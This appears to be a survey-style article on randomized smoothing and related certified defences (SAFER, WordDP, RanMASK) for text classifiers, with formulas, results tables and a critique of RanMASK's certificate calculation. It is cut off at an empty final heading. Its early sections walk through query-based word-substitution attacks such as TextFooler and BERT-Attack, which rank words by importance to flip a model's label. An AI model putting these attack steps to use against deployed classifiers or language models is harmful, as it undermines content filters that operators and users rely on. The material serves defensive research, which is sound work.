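# Randomized smoothing and ensemble inference as defences for text classifiers, and their computational cost

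## How text classifiers are attacked, and what a smoothed classifier is

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews, or abusive and acceptable comments. Companies use them to rank products and filter online discussion. Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown that very small edits, such as a synonym or a typing error, can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong category, although a human reader would still sort the text correctly.

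Randomized smoothing is a defence against such edits. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of each incoming text, runs the classifier on every copy and returns the most common category. This usually works well only after perturbed training, in which the classifier learns from texts altered by the same kind of randomness. Ensemble inference is the broader term for combining several predictions into one answer, whether they come from altered copies of one input or from several models. Another family of defences, inference-only randomization, leaves the trained model unchanged and adds randomness only when the model is in use. Each copy requires one forward pass, meaning one run of the model on one text, so the computation needed for a vote grows with the number of copies.

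Most published tests of these defences used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or models of similar size. Newer models have the same weakness. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delayed flights flips the sentiment label that a large language model returns.

### How a query-based attack proceeds

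A classifier gives each text a score for every possible label. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Commercial services often show these scores to the user. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a sentiment service that returns separate values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The scores help attackers as well as customers. A query-based attack needs no knowledge of the model's design, parameters or training data. The attacker submits texts and uses the returned labels and scores to search for a harmful edit.

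Take the headline "Season grades for every college football team this fall", an example from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. The right label is Sports. Suppose that the classifier gives Sports a score of 0.95. The attacker first removes one word at a time and asks again. Without "football" the score might drop to 0.60, and without "every" it might stay at 0.95. The size of the drop is the word's importance score:

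I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

Here x is the text, y is its true label and F_y is the classifier's score for y. In the example, "football" has an importance score of 0.35 and "every" has a score of 0.

The attacker then works down the ranking from the most important word, trying a list of replacements for each word and keeping the one that lowers the Sports score most. The search ends when the label flips or the attacker runs out of words or queries. A successful attack might produce "Season scores for every college fo0tba1l team this fall", which a human reader would still label Sports.

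Three programs that follow this plan recur throughout the literature.

- TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, draws up to 50 synonyms for each word, discards those with the wrong part of speech, and rejects any edit that moves the meaning of the sentence too far by an automatic measure of similarity.
- TextBugger adds misspellings to near-synonyms: it inserts a space, drops a letter, swaps two neighbouring letters or substitutes a look-alike character, so that an important word turns into one that the model's vocabulary lacks.
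- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, masks words instead of deleting them when it computes importance, and then has a second copy of BERT propose replacements that fit the surrounding sentence.

The usual test datasets are AG News and IMDB, two collections of labelled texts. AG News contains short news items, 43 words long on average, each labelled with one of four topics (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology). IMDB contains film reviews of about 215 words on average, each labelled positive or negative. The table gives the results that Li and colleagues reported in 2020 for BERT without any defence.

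| Attack | Dataset | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| TextFooler | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

An attacker can fool a classifier by changing a smaller share of the words in a long review than in a short news item. The AG News figures should be treated with some caution, because some of the altered items may no longer mean quite the same thing. TextFooler had to change more than a fifth of the words there, and the similarity between original and altered texts averaged only 0.57, against 0.86 on IMDB.

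Most of the attack's strength comes from ranking words by importance. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead, keeping the share of words changed and everything else the same, BERT still labelled 80.8% of AG News texts correctly, compared with 12.5% when importance scores guided the choice. A defence that only corrupts the attacker's importance scores could therefore weaken the attack considerably, and inference-only randomization relies on this.

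The result also depends on the limits placed on the attacker. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) limited the number of queries TextFooler could make and the share of words it could change (30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB). Under these limits, undefended BERT kept 36.8% accuracy on AG News, about three times the figure in the table. Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the dataset, model and attack have the same names.

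### The smoothed classifier

An obvious response is to add attacked texts to the training data. When Jin and colleagues tried this on a set of one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, which is still too low to count as a defence. Smoothing changes how the system arrives at its answer, without searching for attacks.

Call the ordinary trained model the base classifier, f. It labels one text in one run. Let x̃ stand for a randomly altered version of the text x, with some words swapped or hidden, for instance. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over all such alterations:

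g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x̃) = c)

The probability P(f(x̃) = c), written p, is the vote share of label c. The hope is that an edit that fools f on one wording will fail on most random variants of that wording, and averaging over the variants also steadies the output.

The defender cannot compute p exactly, because there are too many variants to run. If each of the 43 words in an average AG News item had 100 possible substitutes, there would be 10^86 variants. The defender instead estimates p from a sample. If f labels three of five altered headlines as Sports, the observed share is 0.6, but so small a sample could easily have come from a classifier that returns Sports much less often. The defender therefore computes a confidence lower bound, which is a value that the true p exceeds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The usual way to compute it is the Clopper–Pearson method,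 which dates from 1934 and finds the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. For three votes out of five, the bound is about 0.19. For 60 out of 100, the same observed share, it is about 0.51. The bound stays below 1 even when the sample is unanimous. After 100 identical votes, it is 0.93 at 99.9% confidence.

A label with more than half of the votes has beaten all the others together. Let Δ be the most that any allowed edit could shift the vote share. If the lower bound on p, less Δ, is still above one half, then no allowed edit can change the label that g returns. This proof is called a certificate. It holds at the stated confidence level and covers every allowed edit, including those that no attack program has tried. In the example with 60 votes out of 100, the bound of 0.51 would certify the label only if Δ were below 0.01, whereas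 a bound of 0.93 would allow any Δ below 0.43. The mathematical work in each method is finding a usable value of Δ, which depends on the edits the defender allows for and the kind of randomness that goes into x̃.

This calculation uses only the outputs of f, so f can be of any size or design. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the most scalable certification method, but notes that it is defined for classification and does not extend directly to models that generate text. Wang and colleagues use the same definition of g and the same Clopper–Pearson interval, with large language models as f.

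### From noise on images to noise on words

The idea came from work on images. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) observed that most earlier defences had been "best effort" and that attackers had broken them soon after publication. They borrowed differential privacy, which adds noise to a calculation on a database so that changing one record can barely affect the distribution of results. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, added a layer of noise to the network, and averaged the scores over repeated runs. This limited how far a small change to the pixels could move the average.

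Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, simplified the procedure and proved the best possible bound for it. They add Gaussian noise to the image, a random amount for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and take a vote over the labels. If the leading label has a vote share of at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns that label for every image within a distance of

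R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from the original. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length of the change across all pixels. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: it is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at p = 0.9 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.9 therefore certifies a radius of 0.64.

The proof uses the worst base classifier consistent with the observed vote share. This classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For it, a change of length d reduces the vote share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back to a probability. The vote share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), and because this is the worst case, the same guarantee holds for every other base classifier with vote share p.

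More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to recognize, so p tends to fall. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images may mislabel noisy ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one of their smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% were both labelled correctly and certified at radius 0.5.

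None of this carries over directly to text, because words are discrete and cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A defender can add Gaussian noise to the lists of numbers that models use internally to represent words, but a radius in that space does not determine which sentences an attacker may write. Attackers replace whole words or characters, and the natural measure of the change is the number of words that differ. The noise has to take a matching form. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random with others of similar meaning, and Zeng and colleagues hide a random selection of words behind a blank marker.

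### Three measures of accuracy

Researchers use three figures to report how well these defences work. Clean accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly without an attack. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after a particular attack program has run its search. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and that the defender has a certificate for. A certificate alone is not enough because g can give a text the same wrong label under every allowed edit.

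In 2020, Ye and colleagues reported that an undefended BERT model had a clean accuracy of 91% on IMDB and an accuracy of 20.1% under TextFooler. After smoothing, its certified accuracy was 87.35%.

High accuracy under attack means only that one program, with one budget, failed to find a harmful edit, and a stronger program may later succeed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the allowed set. This bound is often pessimistic, because the calculation assumes the worst about f and may fail to certify a text whose label no attacker could change. A certificate also describes g, whereas a working system can only estimate g's output from a finite sample of votes. Cohen and colleagues have the system abstain when the leading label's margin could be due to chance, and they note that an attacker may be able to force an abstention by pushing the vote close to a tie.

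The larger reservation is that the 87.35% holds only if every replacement comes from a synonym table that the defender fixed in advance, although the attacker may change every word in a review. Ye and colleagues filled the table with words whose similarity was at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 is identical. The published version of TextFooler accepts a similarity of 0.7, so it may use words that are not in the table. A misspelling such as "fo0tba1l" is in no synonym table, so the certificate does not protect against it.

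## Averaging over random synonym swaps (SAFER)

SAFER makes random copies of a text by swapping words for synonyms. The defender can certify the text if the winning margin in the vote exceeds a threshold that depends only on the synonym table and the words in the text. Ye and colleagues designed the method for word substitution alone, so it does not cover edits that add, remove or reorder words.

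### Two sets of similar words

Below, X is a whole text and x is a single word in it. SAFER gives every word two sets of similar words, one for the attacker and one for the defender.

- The synonym set S_x contains x and the words that the attacker may put in its place. Ye and colleagues built it from GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words according to the other words that appear near them. They adjusted the vectors so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart, and then applied the similarity threshold of 0.8.
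- The perturbation set P_x contains the words that the defender may draw when making random copies. The defender collects every word that a chain of synonyms connects to x and keeps the K words closest to x. By default, K is 100. If the chain connects fewer than K words, P_x contains all of them.

The attacker carefully chooses swaps from S_x once, while the defender makes thousands of copies of the text, replacing each word x with a member of P_x drawn uniformly at random. Because P_x includes x itself, a word with 100 options stays the same in about one in 100 copies, and a word without synonyms never changes.

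The perturbation sets need to be large because the random copies of an attacked text should look much like those of the original. Suppose the attacker replaces "film" with "movie". The defender, who sees only the attacked text, draws from the set for "movie" instead of the set for "film". If the two sets share most of their words, the replacement will hardly affect the vote.

### The overlap bound

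The theorem measures this similarity with the overlap of a word:

q_x = min |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|, over all x′ in S_x

The fraction is the share of x's perturbation set that is also in the perturbation set of its synonym x′. We take the minimum over synonyms because the attacker may choose the one with the least overlap. If the overlap is 1, swapping the word has no effect on the random copies.

The theorem requires P_x and P_x′ to be the same size, and the construction ensures this. Two synonyms belong to the same chain, so their sets either both contain K words or both contain the entire chain. In the second case the sets are identical and q_x is 1, so words with few relatives do not weaken the robustness guarantee.

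For a whole text, the bound is

q_X = 1 − ∏ q_x

The product runs over the words that the attacker may change. If the attacker may change only R of them, the product runs over the R words with the smallest overlaps. A defender wants q_x high for each word and q_X low for the text. q_X is SAFER's value for Δ, the most that any allowed edit can shift a label's vote share.

A small example shows why the bound holds. Suppose a text has two words, each with four options, and an attacker replaces both with synonyms that share three of those four options. The original and the attacked text each have 16 equally likely copies, and 3 × 3 = 9 of them belong to both. The base classifier gives a copy the same label whichever text it came from, so these nine contribute equally to both votes. Only the other seven can change a label's share of the vote, so that share can change by at most q_X = 7/16, or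 about 0.44.

In the worst case, all seven copies that belong only to the original vote for the right label, and all seven that belong only to the attacked text vote for the runner-up. The right label then loses 7/16 of the vote and the runner-up gains 7/16, so the gap between them shrinks by twice q_X. This gives the test for a certificate:

p₁ − p₂ > 2q_X

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels on the text the defender received. With two labels, the test is equivalent to p₁ − q_X > 1/2. With more labels, it is easier to pass than that inequality, because a label with 45% of the vote can lead by a wide margin if its nearest rival has 10%.

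Ye and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. For any text and any pair of top vote shares, they construct a base classifier that produces those shares and for which some allowed attack does as much damage as the bound permits. Improving the bound therefore requires more information about the model.

Suppose every swappable word has an overlap of 0.95 and the votes split 0.70 to 0.30, a gap of 0.40. With three swappable words, q_X is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143, and the text gets a certificate because the gap exceeds the required 0.285. With seven, q_X is about 0.302 and the gap would have to exceed 0.603, so the text gets no certificate. With 14, even a unanimous vote would not be enough. SAFER can certify a 215-word film review against an attack on every word only if nearly all the words have an overlap of 1 or very close to it.

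The defender must also allow for sampling error. Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 copies of each text and certified at 99% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to stray from the true value. For two labels, the observed gap must exceed 2q_X by 0.046. The text with four swappable words in the example above needs a true gap of 0.371, so its observed gap must reach 0.417. If its true gap were 0.40 and the sample showed exactly that, the text would be robust but could not be certified.

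### Training the base classifier

Ye and colleagues used perturbed training. At each step they took a small batch of training texts, replaced the words with random choices from the same perturbation sets, and updated the model on the altered batch. With BERT, they kept the pre-trained layers fixed and tuned only the top layer.

SAFER needs only queries to certify a classifier, but Ye and colleagues report accuracy for classifiers they trained for the purpose. Someone who can only query a rented classifier is unlikely to match those figures.

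### Results against interval bound propagation

The main alternative in 2020 was interval bound propagation, which certifies a text without sampling. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) take the vectors of all the words permitted at a given position and record the lowest and highest value of each number in the vector. They then carry these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to bound the worst possible error. The text is certified if the correct label still scores highest at that bound.

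The ranges are useful only if training keeps them narrow, so Jia and colleagues trained their models to reduce both ordinary and worst-case error. On IMDB, this raised the certified accuracy of a convolutional neural network (CNN), a small model that scans short runs of words, from 0.1% to 74.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying 1,000 reviews afterwards took five seconds.

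Interval bound propagation needs access to the network's layers, and the ranges it computes widen as the network gets deeper. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried it on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* and found the bounds too loose to use. The method also takes whole-word vectors as input, which Ye and colleagues saw as an obstacle to using it with models that read characters or pieces of words.

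Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with the method of Jia and colleagues and with a similar one from *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019). In this comparison, the attacker could change every word. The Amazon dataset contains product reviews with five possible labels.

| Method | Base classifier | Certified accuracy, IMDB | Certified accuracy, Amazon |
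|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| Interval bounds, Huang and colleagues | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | Character-level CNN | 82.03% | not reported |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | not reported |

With the same kind of base classifier, SAFER's lead on IMDB is only 1.42 percentage points, or about 18 of the 1,250 test reviews, and could be due to chance. The larger gain comes from replacing the CNN with BERT, which interval bounds could not handle. On Amazon, SAFER leads clearly, but it still fails to certify a correct label for three quarters of the reviews. The task probably accounts for much of this. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, later ran SAFER with BERT on Amazon reviews with only two labels, positive and negative, and measured certified accuracies between 86.2% and 90.2%.

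The size of the perturbation sets matters a great deal. Ye and colleagues varied K on IMDB, with a CNN as the base classifier.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

Larger sets overlap more, which lowers q_X and lets the defender certify more of the texts that the classifier gets right. But they also include words less like the original, so the classifier gets fewer texts right before certification. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the chains of synonyms, which can connect words with unrelated meanings. The best set size also depends on the model and the data. When Zhang and colleagues tested BERT on IMDB, certified accuracy was 86.4% with sets of 50 words, 82.8% with 100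 and 75.8% with 250.

Research on non-random bounds like these has continued, mostly with small models. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) train CNNs and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads words in sequence) so that the output changes slowly and smoothly as the word vectors change. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, their CNN has 90.7% accuracy under one attack program, measured only on texts that it had labelled correctly before the attack. The paper calls this figure certified accuracy, but it should not be compared with SAFER's certified accuracy.

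### Whether the defender knows the synonym table

In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), Li, Xu and colleagues compared defences without giving any of them access to the attacker's synonyms. They called it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym table, because a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses. Bouri and colleagues repeated the objection in 2026, although their own guarantee also covers only a fixed list of neighbouring words.

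If the attacker substitutes even one word whose perturbation set shares no words with the original word's set, the overlap at that position is 0. The whole product is then 0 and q_X is 1, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction.

Attack programs do use such unexpected words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the replacements that common methods suggest for the word "Sets". Adjusted GloVe vectors, like those Ye and colleagues used, yield "Defines" and "Establishes", but also "Gambling" and "Toys". When BERT fills in the blank, the candidates include "google" and "facebook". Many of these would change the meaning, and an attacker might have to discard them, but a defender can hardly list in advance all the words an attacker could keep.

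A defender could choose a larger table to be safe, but this would reduce accuracy considerably. Zhao and colleagues ran SAFER with BERT on the larger table from Jia and colleagues. Certified accuracy on IMDB was 69.20%, about 18 points lower than Ye and colleagues had reported with their own table, and barely above the 68.60% that interval bounds achieved with a CNN. On Yelp, a collection of business reviews, SAFER reached 80.63% and interval bounds reached 83.81%. SAFER's advantage over interval bounds therefore depends partly on the choice of table.

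To handle words outside the list, Ye and colleagues suggested adding the unknown-word marker to every synonym set, but they did not test this. It would probably fail under the present theorem, because the marker's perturbation set would have to overlap heavily with that of every word in the vocabulary.

The smoothed classifier may still resist attacks that its certificate does not cover. Zhang and colleagues collected IMDB reviews that fooled an undefended BERT after TextFooler altered them. SAFER labelled 83.8% of them correctly and certified those labels against further swaps from its table. But TextFooler had searched for edits that fool the undefended model, and a search aimed at the smoothed classifier might find more harmful ones.

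CluCERT, Wang and colleagues' 2025 method for large language models, keeps the same form of certificate, requiring the gap between the top two labels to exceed twice a bound on the shift in votes. It finds synonyms using WordNet, a database of word meanings, and vector similarity. It then discards random copies whose meaning seems to have drifted.

### A certificate based on differential privacy

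Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, offered WordDP as a faster alternative to SAFER. It carries over to text the idea that Lecuyer and colleagues had applied to images, with the text as the database and each word as a record. The defender randomizes the classifier so that changing up to L words can raise or lower any label's average score by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that the defender chooses. At worst, the right label's score shrinks by this factor and the runner-up's grows by it. The label is therefore safe if

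s₁ > e^(2ε) × s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the average scores of the top two labels. SAFER limits the difference that an attack can make to a vote share, whereas WordDP limits the ratio. Scores of 0.70 and 0.30 pass the test if ε is below about 0.42.

In theory, the defender should draw altered texts with probabilities that favour those whose scores are close to the original's. Computing these probabilities exactly would take a forward pass for every possible combination of synonyms. WordDP instead draws texts uniformly and gives more weight to those whose scores are closer to the original's, so n samples need only n + 1 forward passes.

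Wang and colleagues measured WordDP as more than 30 times faster than SAFER, and blamed much of SAFER's slowness on computing the intersections of synonym sets. But the overlap q_x depends only on the word, so a defender could compute it once for the whole vocabulary and then look it up. Much of the delay may therefore come from the implementation.

They also tested both methods with an LSTM against PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. Accuracy on the attacked IMDB reviews was 97.2% for WordDP at its best setting, 72.7% for SAFER and 17.2% without a defence. On AG News the figures were 71.9%, 64.7% and 19.4%. WordDP's figures count only attacked versions of texts that it had certified. If its certificates had covered these attacks, its accuracy on AG News should have been close to the model's clean accuracy, which was above 90%.

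WordDP still needs a known synonym table, and the table must meet a stricter condition: all the synonyms of a word must have the same synonym set, which divides the vocabulary into separate groups. In 2019, Jia and colleagues examined such a grouping by following every chain of neighbouring words to its end. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 fell into a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier cannot treat these words as interchangeable and still be accurate.

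## Averaging over randomly masked copies (RanMASK)

RanMASK hides words instead of swapping them, so the defender does not need to know which replacements an attacker will use. Zeng and colleagues published it as a preprint in 2021 and as a longer journal article in 2023. They adapted it from a 2020 defence by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi that hides most of the pixels in an image.

The defender chooses a masking rate ρ, such as 90%, and replaces that share of the words, chosen at random, with a blank marker in each copy of the text. The base classifier labels each masked copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction, as in SAFER. In an example from the journal version, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie", and the defender masks two of the five words in each copy.

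| Masked copy | Label from the base classifier |
|---|---|
| I ___ like ___ movie | Positive |
| I truly ___ this ___ | Negative |
| ___ truly like ___ movie | Positive |
| I ___ ___ this movie | Neutral |
| ___ truly like this ___ | Positive |

Positive wins with three votes out of five. The first copy hides both changed words. Masking the original sentence in the same places would give exactly the same copy, so the copy's vote cannot depend on what the attacker wrote. This holds for a synonym, an unrelated word or a misspelling such as "fo0tba1l", so RanMASK needs no synonym table.

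The argument requires the original and attacked texts to have the same number of words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single inserted word voids the certificate. Inserting a space, as TextBugger does, also voids it, because it turns one word into two. Zeng and colleagues accept that they cannot certify against deletions, since the defender cannot know which words are missing. RanMASK remains a standard baseline for certificates against substitution, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) used it as one.

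### Counting the copies that an attack can reach

Suppose a text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes d. Write C(h, k) for the number of ways to choose k words out of h. There are C(h, k) possible copies, all equally likely, and C(h−d, k) of them show none of the changed words. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k)

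An attack can change votes only in this share of the copies. In the five-word example, only one of the ten ways to show three words hides both changes, so Δ is 0.9.

Some of the copies within reach may have had the wrong label already, and the attacker gains nothing by changing those. Let β be the share of the copies within reach that the base classifier labelled correctly before the attack. At worst, the attacker flips all of these, and the right label loses βΔ of the vote. This product is the largest possible shift in the vote share, which the earlier sections wrote as Δ alone. The text gets a certificate if

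p − βΔ > 0.5

where p is the confidence lower bound on the right label's vote share.

Since β is a proportion, setting it to 1 is always safe. The table below gives the vote share that a 40-word text needs when each copy shows four words. This is close to an average AG News item at a masking rate of 90%. The last column uses β = p, the value Zeng and colleagues chose.

| Changed words | Δ | Vote share needed if β = 1 | Vote share needed if β = p |
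|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.692 | 0.619 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.777 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.855 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| 6 | 0.493 | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| 7 | 0.552 | impossible | impossible |

With seven changed words, more than half of the copies leave at least one of them unmasked, so even a unanimous vote does not guarantee that the majority will stay the same. Choosing β = p allows texts with a weaker majority to be certified, but does not increase the maximum number of changed words that a certificate can cover.

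The masking rate ρ limits how many changed words a certificate can cover. In a long text, the chance that a copy hides all d changed words is roughly ρ^d, and certification requires this chance to exceed one half. At 90% masking, 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, so the limit is again six words. Certifying a text against even one changed word requires masking more than half of it.

### The value of β for the words an attacker would choose

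β depends on which words the attacker changes. The proof is correct for any particular choice, but a certificate has to cover all of them, so it needs the largest β that any choice of d words can produce. The procedure that Zeng and colleagues give for estimating β computes an average instead. It picks d words at random, finds β for that choice from a sample of masked copies, repeats this for many random choices and takes the mean. They ran it with 200 choices of words and 10,000 masked copies for each. The mean was so close to p, on both datasets they tried, that they used p in place of β in all their experiments.

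The mean of β would have been close to p with any classifier. If the d changed words are selected at random, every masked copy has the same chance of leaving at least one of them unmasked, whatever its label. The average of β over all selections therefore equals p exactly, and the small differences in the experiment reflect sampling error. This result can't be generalized to an attacker who picks words by importance score.

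A constructed example shows how the certificate can fail. Suppose a 40-word news item has five words that are plainly about sport, and each copy shows four words. The base classifier returns Sports for every copy that shows at least one of the five, and for 82.5% of the others, so the vote share for Sports is about 0.90. With β = p, the test gives 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.427, or about 0.516, and the text is certified against five changed words. But an attacker who changes those five words affects only copies that were classified as Sports, so the true β is 1. The vote share could fall to 0.473, and if all the other votes went to the same wrong label, that label would win.

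The damage is limited because setting β = 1 is still safe. In a text of this size, only five-word certificates with a vote share between 0.873 and 0.927 lack support from the proof. However, the certificate is meant to rule out confident attacks on topical words, and a text with a few such words may well fall in that range.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied a variant in which the defender hides each word independently with the same probability. They proved that the formula with β = 1 is the best possible when the base classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 and the defender knows only the average score over the masked copies. A smaller β therefore requires more information about the classifier. The defender could search the votes it has already collected for the worst choice of words, without more forward passes.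 But a 40-word text has 658,008 sets of five words, and allowing for sampling error in all of them would cancel much of the gain.

The journal version keeps the average, and later papers have adopted it. *MaskPure* (2024), another masking defence, sets β to p based on the original experiment. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the certificate to systems that rank search results, and also estimates β by averaging over random choices of words.

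### Training, settings and certified results

Zeng and colleagues used perturbed training, hiding a share ρ of the words in each training text. Their base classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same design. Both had been pretrained to fill in masked words, using the same blank marker as RanMASK, so they can partly infer the hidden words.

They tested 1,000 texts from each dataset. For each text, they used 1,000 masked copies to choose the smoothed classifier's label and another 5,000 to compute the lower bound on p at 95% confidence. In the tests with attack programs, they cut the number to 100 copies per query to save time.

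Their main measure is the median certificate, the largest number of word changes that at least half of the test texts are guaranteed to withstand. Texts that the classifier mislabels count as failures. With RoBERTa on AG News, they reported a median of five words at 90% masking, where clean accuracy was 91.1%. The table shows the other masking rates. Its last column, calculated from the formula, gives the most word changes that any 40-word text could withstand, even if all the copies agreed.

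| Masking rate | Clean accuracy | Reported median | Most the formula allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 65% | 95.0% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 3 |
| 85% | 92.2% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 11 |

At the six lowest rates, the reported median is one word more than the formula allows. For example, at 40% masking, one changed word appears in 60% of the copies, so p − βΔ is at most 0.4 when β is p or 1.

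The algorithm printed in the preprint would produce this error. It starts with d = 0 and tests whether p − βΔ is above 0.5. It adds 1 to d each time the test passes and returns d when the test fails. It therefore returns the first number of changed words that fails the test, when it should return the last number that passes. At 40% masking, the test passes for zero changed words and fails for one, so the algorithm returns one instead of zero.

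If the experiments used the loop as printed, the median on AG News at 90% masking is four words. A separate run of RanMASK supports this. In the *CERT-ED* paper, Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on masked AG News texts and found medians of 2, 4 and 4 words at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, compared with the 3, 5 and 5 that Zeng and colleagues had reported. The later paper does not discuss the difference, and it used a different training schedule and number of copies, so the agreement is only suggestive.

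Correcting β as well might lower the figure slightly further. Suppose a 40-word text at 90% masking is certified for four words but not for five when β = p. Its vote share is then between 0.776 and 0.873, and with β = 1 it would be certified for three or four words.

The journal version has the same loop and the same medians. *MaskPure* reports one certified word at a masking rate of 10%. At that rate, a changed word would be visible in nine out of ten copies, and the formula gives no certificate.

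Even a median of three or four words is a substantial guarantee for a text of about 40 words, because the attacker may replace those words with anything. SAFER's certificate can cover a change to every word, but only if the replacements come from the defender's table, so neither certificate implies the other.

### Why masking suits topics better than sentiment

On SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels, the highest reported median was only two words. This required a masking rate of 70% or 80%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% at 30% masking to 83.3% at 70% and 81.4% at 80%. At 90% masking, it was 49.6%, no better than guessing. The same off-by-one error would reduce the median to one word.

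Zeng and colleagues explain the difference with a sentence whose only positive word is "love". If the masking rate is below 50%, most copies keep this word and the vote is positive. Above 50%, most copies contain only neutral words. But a certificate for even one changed word requires a rate above 50%, so such a sentence cannot have both a reliable label and a certificate. A news item usually contains several words that point to its topic, and a copy that keeps any of them may be enough to identify it.

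When Zeng and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier, it was more accurate on longer texts in AG News but not in SST-2. They suggest this is because longer news items contain more topical words, whereas longer review sentences do not contain many more words that express an opinion.

Long reviews are also difficult. Huang and colleagues compared IMDB with a collection of emails, some of them spam, of almost the same average length (231 and 228 words). At 90% masking, RanMASK had a clean accuracy of 97.65% and a median certificate of six words on the emails, compared with 86.87% and two words on the reviews. Raising the masking rate to 95% reduced accuracy on the emails by less than two points, but accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%.

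Part of this difficulty arises because the certificate covers every possible word replacement, including "hate" in place of "love". A good sentiment classifier should change its answer after that replacement, so the sentences it classifies most accurately may be ones it should not be able to certify. The journal version defines an attack as an edit that preserves meaning, but the formula does not use this condition.

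For the attack tests on SST-2, Zeng and colleagues chose a masking rate of 30%, which is too low for any certificate. Masking can still help at this rate because an attack that changes several words often works only if all of them are visible at once, but the certificate is calculated as if every copy that shows a changed word were lost. Accuracy under TextFooler was 12.9%, compared with 5.4% for undefended RoBERTa. They then used a language model to hide the less predictable words more often, on the theory that an attacker is more likely to have written them. This raised accuracy under attack to 23.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. The theorem does not apply to this version because it assumes that every set of words is equally likely to stay visible, and here the attacker's edits influence which words do.

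### Counting votes and averaging scores

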